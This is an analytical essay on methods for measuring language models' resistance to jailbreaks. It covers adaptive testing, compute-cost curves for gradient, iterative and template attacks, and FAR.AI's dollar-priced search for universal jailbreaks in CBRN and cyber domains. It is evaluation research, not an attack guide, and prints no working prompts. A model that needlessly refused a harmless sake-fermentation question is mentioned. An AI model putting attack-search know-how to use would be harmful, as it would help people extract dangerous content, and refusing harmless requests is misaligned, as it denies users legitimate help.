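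Exam boards add new questions to live tests before they know how difficult the questions are. *A Shadow-Test Approach to Adaptive Item Calibration* (van der Linden and Jiang, 2020) describes a way to hide these uncalibrated questions among calibrated ones in an adaptive exam, and to choose both kinds adaptively. The calibrated questions measure each candidate's ability, and the answers to the new ones then show how difficult those are. An evaluator could mix new attacks with known ones in the same way, or run the new attacks on an unchanged reference model.

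Evaluators can also use *item families*. Exam boards save money by *cloning* questions, for instance by changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem, but clones can differ in difficulty. Glas and van der Linden, in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, therefore estimate a distribution of difficulties for each family instead of a difficulty for each clone. In the version that Glas (2005) studied, each clone's parameters are a random draw from a normal distribution tied to the parent question. If only difficulty varies, the difficulty of clone *i* in family *f* is

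*b*ᵢ = *β*_f + *e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ has mean 0 and standard deviation *τ*

Once examiners know a family's average difficulty, *β*_f, and the spread of difficulty within it, *τ*, they can score an answer to a clone that nobody has seen before. These scores are less precise, so the test needs more items to compensate. When the family's average difficulty matches the target's resistance, it needs about 12% more items if *τ* = 0.5 and about 46% more if *τ* = 1. For attacks, a family might consist of many rewordings of one approach. The method works only if the clones given to each target are drawn at random from the family.

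Researchers can also predict a question's difficulty from its text. Truong and colleagues used answers from 172 models to questions from 22 datasets. They had Llama 3 8B turn each question into 4,096 numbers and fitted a linear formula to predict difficulty from them. The predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way. The team then trained a generator to write questions of a requested difficulty. On new requests, the difficulty predicted by the formula differed from the requested difficulty by an average of 0.15, but this figure would stay small even if the formula were wrong, because the formula was also the measure of success.

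In a better check, which used real answers, the researchers generated new questions for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and gave them to models along with the originals. For the eight models they had left out of the calibration, ability estimates from the new questions correlated at 0.81 with estimates from the originals. That is encouraging for questions that resemble old ones, but a formula fitted to old attacks may be badly wrong about a new kind of attack, and its errors may all go in the same direction. If its ratings of every attack on one target are 0.5 too low, the target's estimated resistance will also be 0.5 too low, however many attempts the evaluator makes.

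### Choosing the most damaging attack

An attacker usually picks the attempt most likely to succeed, whereas an examiner picks the question that reveals the most about the candidate. If the difficulties are known, the attacker's choice does not bias the estimate of resistance, for the same reason that an adaptive exam can be scored without accounting for how its questions were chosen. But it wastes attempts, because with *a* = 1, an attack four units above the target's resistance gives one fourteenth as much information as one that matches it.

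Jiang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they compared GETA with two automated red-teaming methods, GPTFuzzer and SAP. They ran each method until it had collected 150 prompts that worked, and every model then scored close to zero. A collection of only successful attacks shows little about how hard they were to find. If the researchers had run each method separately against each model, the number of attempts needed to reach 150 successes would have been a more useful score. It would take about 300 attempts against a model that fails half the time, and about 15,000 against one that fails 1% of the time.

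Choosing the attack that has worked best so far also inflates its measured success rate. Suppose an attacker tries 20 variants ten times each, and each variant works 30% of the time. The best-scoring variant will succeed in 58% of its trials on average. To avoid this, evaluators can choose the attack on one set of tasks and measure it on another, as CAISI did with its new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

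Selection causes a different error with item families. If the attacker draws 20 clones from a family with *τ* = 1 and can tell which is hardest to withstand, that clone's difficulty will on average be 1.87 units above the family's mean. An evaluator who scores it as a typical clone will underestimate the target's resistance by that amount. Measuring the clone on new tasks does not correct the error, because the clone really is harder than the rest. The evaluator has to know how many clones the attacker tried, or calibrate the chosen clone separately.

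### Stopping at the first success

Unlike an adaptive exam, many attackers stop as soon as they succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacker continues until one does, the share of successful attempts in a campaign of *N* attempts is 1/*N*. Its average over many campaigns is

E[1/*N*] = −*p* ln(*p*) / (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 10%, this comes to 26%. The average is too high because campaigns that succeed early count as much as long ones.

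Dividing all successes by all attempts removes this bias if every goal is equally easy. If the goals differ, the hard ones count for more because they take up most of the attempts. For example, a goal with a 50% chance of success per attempt needs two attempts on average, and one with a 1% chance needs 100. The pooled rate for these two goals is about 2/102, or 2%, although their average chance of success is 25.5%.

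The response model can handle the stopping rule because the decision to stop depends only on recorded results. But a campaign that ends at the first success gives only a rough estimate of resistance. With *a* = 1 and equally hard attempts, a campaign of *N* attempts provides 1 − 1/*N* units of information at the estimated resistance, so the standard error never falls below 1, however large *N* is. Evaluators can get more precision by running campaigns on more goals or by repeating the successful attack to see how reliably it works.

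### Turns in one conversation

The response model assumes that, for a given resistance and difficulty, each answer is independent of the others. But in a conversation, each reply can change what the attacker tries next and how the target responds.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that a model's replies can change its score by affecting what users ask next. In its example, ordinary users ask two models for help with writing. Both models give usable answers to 90% of routine requests, but the better model gives usable answers to 70% of difficult requests and the other to only 30%. The better model's answers to routine requests are also more often excellent, which encourages users to ask for something difficult next. In the second turn, it therefore gets mostly difficult requests and succeeds 72% of the time, while the worse model gets mostly routine ones and succeeds 83% of the time.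 An attacker who escalates after every refusal could likewise make the more resistant model score worse, because that model would face stronger attempts.

Dependence between turns also makes scores less certain than they appear. If the results of ten turns have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the formula for clustered samples counts them as only 1.8 independent turns. An evaluator who treats all ten as independent will report a standard error less than half the correct size.

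Longer conversations may make a comparison less precise. Li uses a linear model of a conversation, in which each prompt depends on the previous reply with strength *γ*_P, and each reply depends on the prompt with strength *γ*_M. Every exchange multiplies a chance variation by *γ*_P*γ*_M. If this product is below 1, the variation fades, and the variance of the estimated difference between two AI models falls as the conversation gets longer. If the product is 1, the variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Real conversations are not linear, so these thresholds are only a guide. An evaluator who suspects strong dependence can count each conversation as a single item and run more conversations.

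### Average and worst-case resistance

Questions can be chosen as an examiner would choose them, which suits estimating *average resistance*, or as an attacker would, which suits estimating *worst-case resistance*. Average resistance is the probability that a target withstands an attack drawn at random from a stated population of attacks. Worst-case resistance is the probability that it withstands the most effective attack in that population.

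Suppose one target withstands each of 100 attacks 95% of the time. A second target withstands each of the first 99 attacks 99% of the time but always fails against the last. The second has the higher average rate, at 98%, but its worst-case rate is zero. Which target is safer depends on whether attackers can find and share the attack that always works against the second.

The response model cannot represent this pair if every attack has one fixed difficulty and sharpness. The target with the higher *θ* is then more likely to withstand every attack, so it does better on both measures. The two measures can disagree only when some attacks are unusually effective against particular targets. This violates *measurement invariance*, the condition that a test works the same way for every target. Adaptive attackers look for these weaknesses, so an accurate estimate of *θ* from informative attacks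 can miss the failure that matters most.

In GETA, a model passes an item only if none of its four responses is harmful, which Jiang and colleagues chose as the strictest standard of safety. GETA then scores the model on many items of suitable difficulty rather than searching for the single worst one. The score therefore penalizes a model even if only some of its responses to an item are harmful, but it does not estimate the model's resistance to worst-case attacks.

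A search for the worst case gives only an upper limit on a model's resistance, because the search may have missed a more effective attack. Suppose one model withstands an attacker's best attack 20% of the time, and a second model withstands a weaker attacker's best attack 60% of the time. The second model is not necessarily safer, because an equally thorough search might find an attack that it also withstands only 20% of the time.

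## Comparing models by the computation an attack uses

Evaluators can compare how thoroughly two models were attacked if they measure the resources each attacker used. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure computation. They argue that a limit of ten queries treats all attacks as equally demanding, although a query in one attack may take many times more computation than a query in another. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, and report totals in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

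### From a rate to a curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues call the share of goals reached so far the *risk*. After each query, they record the risk and the average computation spent. These pairs form a *risk-compute curve*, which they summarise with two figures.

The *compute to 50% risk* is the amount of computation at which the curve crosses 50%. If the risk is 40% after 20 TFLOPs and 60% after 30, a straight line between the two points crosses 50% at 25 TFLOPs. If an attack never reaches 50% within the query limit, the value is infinite. *Average efficiency* is the average risk an attacker gains per TFLOP, so a low value means attacking the target takes a lot of computation.

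Average efficiency adds little when an attack reaches 50% risk. Dividing 0.5 by the compute needed to reach that level gives the curve's average slope up to that point, and in all 24 such results on one benchmark, the reported efficiency is within 20% of that slope. Average efficiency is more useful when attacks fall short of 50%, because it still distinguishes between them. Two of the attacks fell short against one version of the open model Tulu 3, but one was about five times as efficient as the other.

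The study covers ten models: Tulu 3 8B at four stages of training, Qwen2.5 in three sizes, Qwen3-4B, a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-8B. It uses three attacks:

- GCG, the gradient attack, uses the target's internal weights.
- PAIR, the iterative attack, has a second AI model revise each prompt after seeing the target's response and the judge's verdict.
- JailBroken, the template attack, cycles through ready-made templates and ignores the target's responses, which makes it static.

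The researchers took 200 goals from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, with some overlap. Each attack had up to ten queries per goal and stopped at the first success, and the researchers averaged the results over ten random seeds. They tested Qwen3-8B only with prompts that GCG had developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, so the full comparison covers nine models.

### Equal rates at different costs

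The iterative attack reached 97% of the HarmBench goals against both Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. On JailbreakBench the two rates were also close, at 96% and 94%, but reaching 50% risk took 36.7 TFLOPs against the smaller model and 48.3 against the larger one. The rates don't reflect this difference because the attack had reached nearly all the goals by the tenth query. A larger model takes more computation to run, which accounts for some of the 32% increase.

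That complication does not arise when comparing different attacks on the same target. All three attacks succeeded on every JailbreakBench goal against the base version of Tulu 3, which had not yet been trained to refuse requests. Reaching a 50% success rate took 9.0 TFLOPs with the template attack, 11.2 with the iterative attack and 60.0 with the gradient attack. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* similarly found that prompt-rewriting attacks were more efficient than optimisation-based ones.

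Comparing versions of one model also avoids differences in size. Tulu 3 was trained first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The template attack's success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 51% after the first stage to 73% after the second and 88% after the third, while the compute to 50% risk fell from 51.8 to 37.1 to 27.3 TFLOPs. Both measures suggest that the later training weakened the model's resistance.

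The gradient attack had a 58% success rate against each of the last two stages and took 482.9 and 494.1 TFLOPs, respectively. The 95% intervals are about ±24 and ±20, so the difference could easily be chance, though Ehghaghi and colleagues call it a notably higher barrier for the final version.

### The Qwen3 reversal

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalised both unsafe answers and excessive refusals. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its score on an automated safety measure rose from about 60 to over 97.

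The models' ranking depends on the attack. On HarmBench, the iterative attack succeeded on 98% of goals against the original model and 75% against the safety-trained one. The gradient attack succeeded on 36% against the original and 67% against the safety-trained one. The ranking reverses in the same way on JailbreakBench.

| Attack (JailbreakBench) | Success, Qwen3-4B | Success, SafeRL | TFLOPs to 50%, Qwen3-4B | TFLOPs to 50%, SafeRL |
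|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 96% | 74% | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Template | 83% | 84% | 24.2 | 29.4 |
| Gradient | 28% | 63% | not reached | 233.3 |

The two models are the same size, so size cannot explain the reversal. Chance cannot explain it either, because the 95% intervals on the success rates for the iterative and gradient attacks are at most three points either way. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used prompts in natural language, while the gradient attack produces odd strings of tokens that the model never saw in training. That could explain why the training didn't help against the gradient attack, but not why it made the model weaker.

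"Not reached" means only that ten queries were not enough. If every query had the same chance of success, an attack that reaches 36% of goals in ten queries would pass 50% on the 16th query. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of attack for up to 128 steps in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

The models' ranking can also change within a single attack. On HarmBench, the original model was more robust than the safety-trained model when the iterative attack used little computation, but less robust when it used more. Under the template attack, the safety-trained model took more computation to attack overall, but less per unit of risk for cybercrime and other illegal activities.

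These results violate measurement invariance. In the definition that *Position* takes from the statistician William Meredith, a result *X* depends on the underlying trait *ξ* but not on which group *g* produced it:

F(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = F(*X* | *ξ*)

Here *X* is the outcome of an attack, *ξ* is resistance and *g* is the target. This example treats each ten-query attack as one item in the response model, with *a* = 1. Based on the HarmBench rates, the safety-trained model's resistance is 2.8 units higher than the original's under the iterative attack and 1.3 units lower under the gradient attack. A different value of *a* would change the size of these gaps but not their signs. No single resistance value for each model fits both results, so the two models can't be ranked overall.

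An evaluator can still rank the two models for a stated mix of attackers. If every attacker uses either the iterative or the gradient attack, attacks on HarmBench succeed less often on average against the safety-trained model only when more than 57% of attackers use the iterative one. Anyone can download both models' weights, so the gradient attack is a realistic threat. It matters less for a model offered only as a hosted service, but prompts developed on one model can still work on another. Prompts developed on Qwen2.5 0.5B worked against Qwen3-8B on 15% of HarmBench goals.

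Reversals like this are not rare. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) put the same malicious text in either the output or the description of an agent's tool. Ranking the 13 models by the worse of the two results, instead of by tool output alone, reversed the order of 15 of the 78 model pairs. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports an average success rate of 9% for 30 attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, but one of them succeeded 82% of the time.

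The iterative attack's success rates in *Risk Under Pressure* may be too high, because the judge saw the attacker's latest prompt but not the original goal. In one of the paper's examples, nine rounds of revision turned a request about illegal downloads into one about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a successful attack. If the safety-trained model refused more of these harmless requests, part of its advantage under this attack would be spurious.

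### How much of the cost comes from size

Running a language model takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter for each *token* (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. The same query therefore takes about 15 times as much computation on Qwen2.5 7B as on Qwen2.5 0.5B. Howe and colleagues pointed out that attacking a larger model always takes more FLOPs, because every attack in their study had to run the target.

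Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the gradient attack needs about twenty times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the larger of these two models, and conclude that the larger model is genuinely more resistant to it. If all of the attack's computation grew in proportion to the target's size, size would account for a factor of 15 and greater resistance for only the remaining factor of 1.3.

The success rates suggest a larger role for resistance. On HarmBench, the gradient attack's success rate was 99% against the small model and 73% against the large one. If every query to a given model had the same chance of success, that chance would be 37% for the small model and 12% for the large one, so an attacker would need about three times as many queries on average against the large model. The computation per query would then have risen only about sevenfold. Both estimates are rough, but they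 imply that size explains a factor of 7 to 15, and resistance a factor of 1.3 to 3.

Howe and colleagues tried to remove the effect of model size by dividing the attack's computation by the computation used to pretrain the target. This works well for their Pythia models, which all learned from the same amount of text. For Qwen2.5, they estimate that the 0.5B model learned from 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones from 10.5 trillion. On that estimate, pretraining the 7B model took only about nine times as much computation as pretraining the 0.5B model, so the twentyfold rise in attack computation would shrink to 2.3. It would shrink to 1.3 if the 0.5B model had also been trained on 10.5 trillion tokens.

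Other evidence on size is mixed. In most of Howe and colleagues' tests, models had to classify text, and attacks on different sizes of Qwen2.5 needed similar numbers of steps. In their one test with harmful requests, larger models were more robust. *HarmBench* (2024) found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### The cost of the judge

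The absolute figures in *Risk Under Pressure* also need care. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of accounting as adding up the computation of the target, the attacker and the judge. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which takes about 16 billion FLOPs per token. Its instructions are roughly 240 tokens long, and a response that fills the 1,500-character limit adds perhaps 350. One verdict on such a response would therefore take about 9 TFLOPs, not counting the attacker's prompt.

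Yet the template attack's reported total for reaching 50% risk against Qwen2.5 0.5B is only 8.2 TFLOPs on HarmBench and 8.5 on JailbreakBench. Judging a single long response would take more computation than either total. The totals could still be right if most responses were short, or if the first query reached more than half the goals and the researchers drew the curve from zero to that point. Until it is clear how the study counted computation, comparing ratios within it is safer than comparing its TFLOPs with another study's.

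If the judge does use a fixed amount of about 9 TFLOPs per query, that would roughly reconcile the two estimates of the effect of size, because the total computation per query would grow more slowly than the target.

A fixed amount of computation for the judge would also affect one of the paper's main conclusions. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation against the 7B model as against the 0.5B model, while the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues infer that scale protects strongly against the gradient attack and hardly at all against the template attack. But the gradient attack runs much more computation on the target at each step, so its total depends mostly on the target's size. The template attack runs the target once per query, so the judge accounts for much of the total when the target is small. An attacker who read the responses instead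 of using a judge would not need that computation. The success rates support a weaker version of the conclusion, since the template attack's rate fell only from 99% to 94%, while the gradient attack's fell from 99% to 73%.

### Other ways to count effort

*TRACE* (2026) avoids the problem of size by using a ratio. It divides the average effort per goal by the success rate to get the effort per success, then divides the result for a defended model by the result for the same model without the defence. A value of 1 means the defence made no difference. The same idea can be applied to the compute needed to reach 50% risk on JailbreakBench. Qwen3's safety training raised that compute by a factor of 1.6 for the iterative attack and 1.2 for the template attack. The gradient attack has no such ratio because it never reached 50% against the original model, but its average efficiency roughly tripled.

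A ratio like this is suitable for judging a defence, but not for ranking unrelated models. A very weak model may take ten times as much computation to attack once a defence is added, and still be easier to attack than another model with no added defence.

He and colleagues prefer to count queries to the target model. Nobody outside the company that runs a closed model knows how many FLOPs it uses, but anyone can count queries. Providers also limit queries and may suspend accounts that send many harmful ones, so an attacker with plenty of computation may still be unable to continue. A query to a large model counts the same as a query to a small one, so the target's size doesn't directly affect the measure.

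Counting only calls to the target model hides other differences in the computation attacks use. He and colleagues tested 11 attacks and reported calls to the attacking model separately, because the automated attack that needed the fewest target calls, 3.9 per goal on average, did so partly by making many calls to its own attacking model. The ranking again depends on the budget. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a search guided by an AI model beat random variation of the prompt by 60.5% to 43.5% after five target calls, but after 100 calls random variation led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

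Neither unit measures the work of inventing an attack or the money an attacker spends. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which also counted total FLOPs, notes that looking up a ready-made jailbreak would count as using no computation. The templates in *Risk Under Pressure* have the same advantage over the gradient attack, which has to search for a new prompt each time. If a developer trains its next model to resist those templates, someone will have to devise new ones, and the old compute curve does not show how long that will take.

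## Pricing a jailbreak in dollars

The cost of an attack can also be measured in dollars, even on closed models, because anyone who pays for the queries knows what they cost. In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by the dollar cost of finding a *universal jailbreak*. FAR.AI defines this as an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. To make the costs comparable, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) leaves out every attack that adapts to its target.

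### The same attacks for every model

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 components, mostly adapted from public jailbreaks, that combine into more than 100 million different attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand without tailoring them to any particular model. The researchers used the same 1,500 candidates for every model.

The goals were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every candidate on every goal would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers worked in three stages. They first tried each candidate on eight goals per domain and kept it for a domain if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining candidates on 24 other goals in that domain and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they tried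 these on all 72 goals and required them to work on 75%.

A shared pool keeps the attacker's strength constant. Because 1,000 of the candidates are random draws, the results can also be used to estimate what share of the whole pool works against each model, with a calculable margin of error.

The researchers excluded adaptive attacks because running a new search against each model would have been too expensive with so many candidates and goals. They also note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. Excluding them therefore probably overstates robustness most for the models at the top of the ranking.

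### What the search found

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Repetition alone explains little of this. When the researchers sent each of the 360 unmodified requests ten times, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude with none.

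FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested. But in the technical report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that works in at least one domain, and no candidate was universal in biology against Grok 4.5.

The judge's errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. Timm and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The judge wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those rates applied to every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%.

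In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The misses must be uneven across attacks, because the same calculation would rule out any universal jailbreak for explosives, and the search found some. The judge may still be partly responsible for the good results in biology, but there is also evidence of real protection, since the providers blocked at least 80% of the unmodified biology requests before the model generated anything. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave said that developers had started with biology and that safeguards take about a year to mature.

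The researchers found that the judge missed successful attacks at similar rates for Gemini and the older Grok 4.3, and concluded that its errors do not affect comparisons between models. However, they have no estimate for the most resistant models, because none of the 200 labelled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a successful attack.

### From total spending to the price of one jailbreak

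The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the report's appendix models an attacker who takes candidates in random order and tries each on eight goals. If a candidate works on at least four, the attacker tests it on more goals, up to 103 in total, and stops at the first candidate that reaches a 75% success rate. A test of 103 attempts is just large enough to tell an 85% success rate from a 75% one, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a candidate and a 20% risk of wrongly rejecting one.

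The estimated cost is

cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*n*/*W*) × *R*

where *c* is the average price of an attempt, *s* is the average chance of passing the eight-goal screen, *n* is the number of candidates, and *W* is the number of them expected to pass both tests. *R* is a correction for jailbreaks that resemble each other.

To calculate *W*, Timm and colleagues first lower the scores of mediocre candidates. They count a success rate of 50% or less as zero and one of 90% or more as perfect, with a sliding scale in between. A candidate that works on 70% of goals then has about a 1% chance of passing the full test, compared with 37% for one that works on 75% and 97% for one that works on 80%.

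Suppose an attempt costs ten cents, 5% of 1,000 candidates pass the screen, and 20 of these would pass the full test. On average, the attacker makes 12.75 attempts per candidate and goes through 50 candidates, which costs about $64.

The correction *R* can change this figure a lot. The researchers measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. If the 20 jailbreaks in the example are equally reliable and every pair has an overlap of one half, then *R* = 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the price rises from $64 to about $670.

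Timm and colleagues reason that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. That is true for a developer fixing the weaknesses, since a single fix might stop all the variations. But an attacker who draws candidates at random will find one of 20 working jailbreaks after about 50 tries, however similar the 20 are. The correction for similarity is therefore better read as a measure of how many separate weaknesses a model has than as part of this attacker's cost.

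The appendix also prices an attacker who skips the screen and gives every candidate the full test. These are the estimates for the four domains in which the search found jailbreaks:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
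| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The two ways of calculating the cost give opposite answers about where Grok 4.5 is weakest, so a developer's choice of what to fix first could depend on which one they use. In the launch post, which uses simple averages, cyber is the cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the table, it is the most expensive of the four. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar to each other or only just reached 75%.

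Grok was cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini at every setting the researchers tried, and Claude and GPT remained the most expensive. The prices were much less stable than this ranking. Gemini's median price across the five domains ranged from $285 to $3,300, depending only on how many goals the attacker used for screening.

### The bound when nothing works

If no candidate works, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues use the *rule of three*. If a share *p* of all possible combinations works, the chance of finding none in *n* random draws is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of the combinations work, and so that an attacker would need at least 333 candidates on average.

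That is weaker reassurance than it may seem, because 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000 working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but that bound applies only to the average attacker. If 0.3% of the pool worked, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 candidates.

The appendix's $14,200 bound for biology is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. If testing all the candidates cost *S* dollars and none worked, the average cost of a success is at least *S*/3 by the rule of three. A bound of $14,200 would therefore mean spending nearly $43,000 on one domain. But 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply that the whole random search on Grok 4.5 cost only about $3,650. One domain's share, a fifth of that, is about $730, so the bound for biology should be about $240.

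It also gives $14,200 for every other combination of model and domain without a jailbreak, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. The figure is the same with and without the screen. Where the search found jailbreaks, screening cut the estimated price by a factor of about 5 to 11. Screening should save even more where almost nothing passes the screen, because the attacker makes eight attempts per candidate instead of 103. If $14,200 is the right bound without screening, the bound with it would be about $1,100.

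FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost varies by more than a hundredfold depends on this bound, since $14,200 is 245 times $58. For an attacker who does not screen, the same bound is only 15 to 20 times Grok's prices and as little as 2.3 times Gemini's. The evidence supports the order of the models much better than the size of the price gaps between them.

### How much of the gap is price

The models can also be compared by counts, which don't depend on prices. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 6.3% were universal against Grok 4.5 (95% interval 5.0% to 8.0%) and 1.8% against Gemini (1.1% to 2.8%). For Claude and GPT, the upper limit on this rate is 0.3%. Grok's observed rate is 21 times that limit, and Gemini's is six times.

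A jailbreak of Gemini cost 4.8 times as much as one of Grok, mostly because the search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks against Grok. The search also cost 1.4 times as much for Gemini, about $5,000 compared with $3,650 for Grok.

The bills depend on the number of attempts and the length of the responses as well as the providers' prices. More candidates probably survived the first stage against Grok, so it would have faced more attempts in later stages, and the difference in price per attempt may be larger than 1.4. A refusal is usually shorter than a full answer, and a request that the provider blocks at once produces no output to pay for. A good filter can therefore make each failed attempt cheaper, which lowers the estimated price of a jailbreak unless the filter also stops enough attacks to offset the savings.

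The dollar cost of a jailbreak can also change when the safeguards don't. If Google halved what it charges for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost of a jailbreak would fall from $278 to $139. Reporting the number of attempts along with the dollar cost would let readers distinguish a change in pricing from a change in safeguards.

The price covers only model usage fees, not the expert's time or the work of building the search tools. FAR.AI warns that its figures are for an attacker who already has those tools, so they measure relative difficulty rather than a jailbreak's market price.

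A jailbreak's price also doesn't measure how much harm it enables. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by their scope, their ease of use and the capability an attacker gains, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

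The price also doesn't count needless refusals. Gleave said in the interview that Claude Fable 5 had treated a question about how sake is fermented as a biology risk and passed it to an older model. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that tests refusals under common adversarial techniques and also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

### From expert search to adaptive attack

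Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the average success rates of the expert and random searches had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively.

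The counts fit this reading. Each candidate is an item, which a model passes if the candidate is not universal against it. With *a* = 1 in the response model, Gemini's resistance is 1.30 units higher than Grok's under random search and 1.36 units higher under expert search. For both models, the expert's candidates were about 3.9 units more difficult than those from random search. The similarity of the two resistance gaps is encouraging, but it comes from only two models, and both sets of candidates use the same 67 components.

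Random search put the models and domains in nearly the same order, and it needs no expert judgement once the pool exists. That makes it useful for ranking models cheaply against static attacks.

It is much weaker evidence about adaptive attackers. The expert relied on experience of what tends to work and did not revise the candidates after seeing how a model responded. The correlation also leaves out Claude and GPT, the two models for which adaptive attacks matter most, because static ones had failed. Gleave estimated that a determined expert could still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks. Both have the same score on the leaderboard, so it cannot show which would last longer.

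Another test with fixed conditions reverses the order of the two weaker companies. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) rates 18 models on 19 public benchmarks, using reworded requests and simulated work settings. Higher scores mean lower risk. xAI, Grok's developer, scored 65.4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and 71.2 for cyber risks, while Google scored 60.9 and 52.3. These are company averages that can include older models, and a model's capability lowers its score, so the two tests can disagree without either being wrong.

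### Two versions of Grok

The fixed pool works best for comparing versions of one model. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July, with the same candidates, goals and judge. A difference between the versions therefore can't come from a stronger attacker, as it could with CAISI's tailored attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Grok 4.5 was better than Grok 4.3 in one domain, biology. Ten expert candidates were universal there against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. If the versions were equally vulnerable and the ten candidates independent, the chance of all ten working only on the older version would be about 1 in 1,000. They may not be independent, since one new filter could stop several similar attacks. The threshold can also exaggerate a small improvement, because a candidate that falls from 76% to 74% is no longer counted. In the other four domains,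 the newer version had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more, and random search found more against it overall. A single price for each version would hide the improvement in biology.

The test could not have detected any progress at the other two companies, because Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and their successors had no universal jailbreaks.

### When the standard changes

The leaderboard accompanies a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, under which none of the listed attacks, or easily found combinations of them, should work reliably. FAR.AI describes passing as a minimum, not proof of security. It plans to add models as they come out and to raise the standard as attacks improve, eventually including adaptive attacks in it.

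Raising the standard means old scores can't be compared with new ones. If version 2.0 contains stronger attacks, a model that cost $278 to jailbreak under version 1.0 might cost $50 even though the model hasn't changed. The security company CalypsoAI saw a similar effect on its leaderboard, where a new set of 10,000 attack prompts lowered average scores by 12.5% across the models tested.

FAR.AI could measure such a shift with a bridge study, running both versions of the standard on the same models. All the models on the leaderboard are closed, so FAR.AI would have to do this while their providers still offer them unchanged. Keeping the old attacks as anchors is riskier, because FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report to help them improve their safeguards, and they may now train their models to resist those attacks. A fresh random draw from the same 67 components would have about the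 same average difficulty and would avoid the exact combinations the companies have seen, but it would not help if the companies had learned to block the components themselves.

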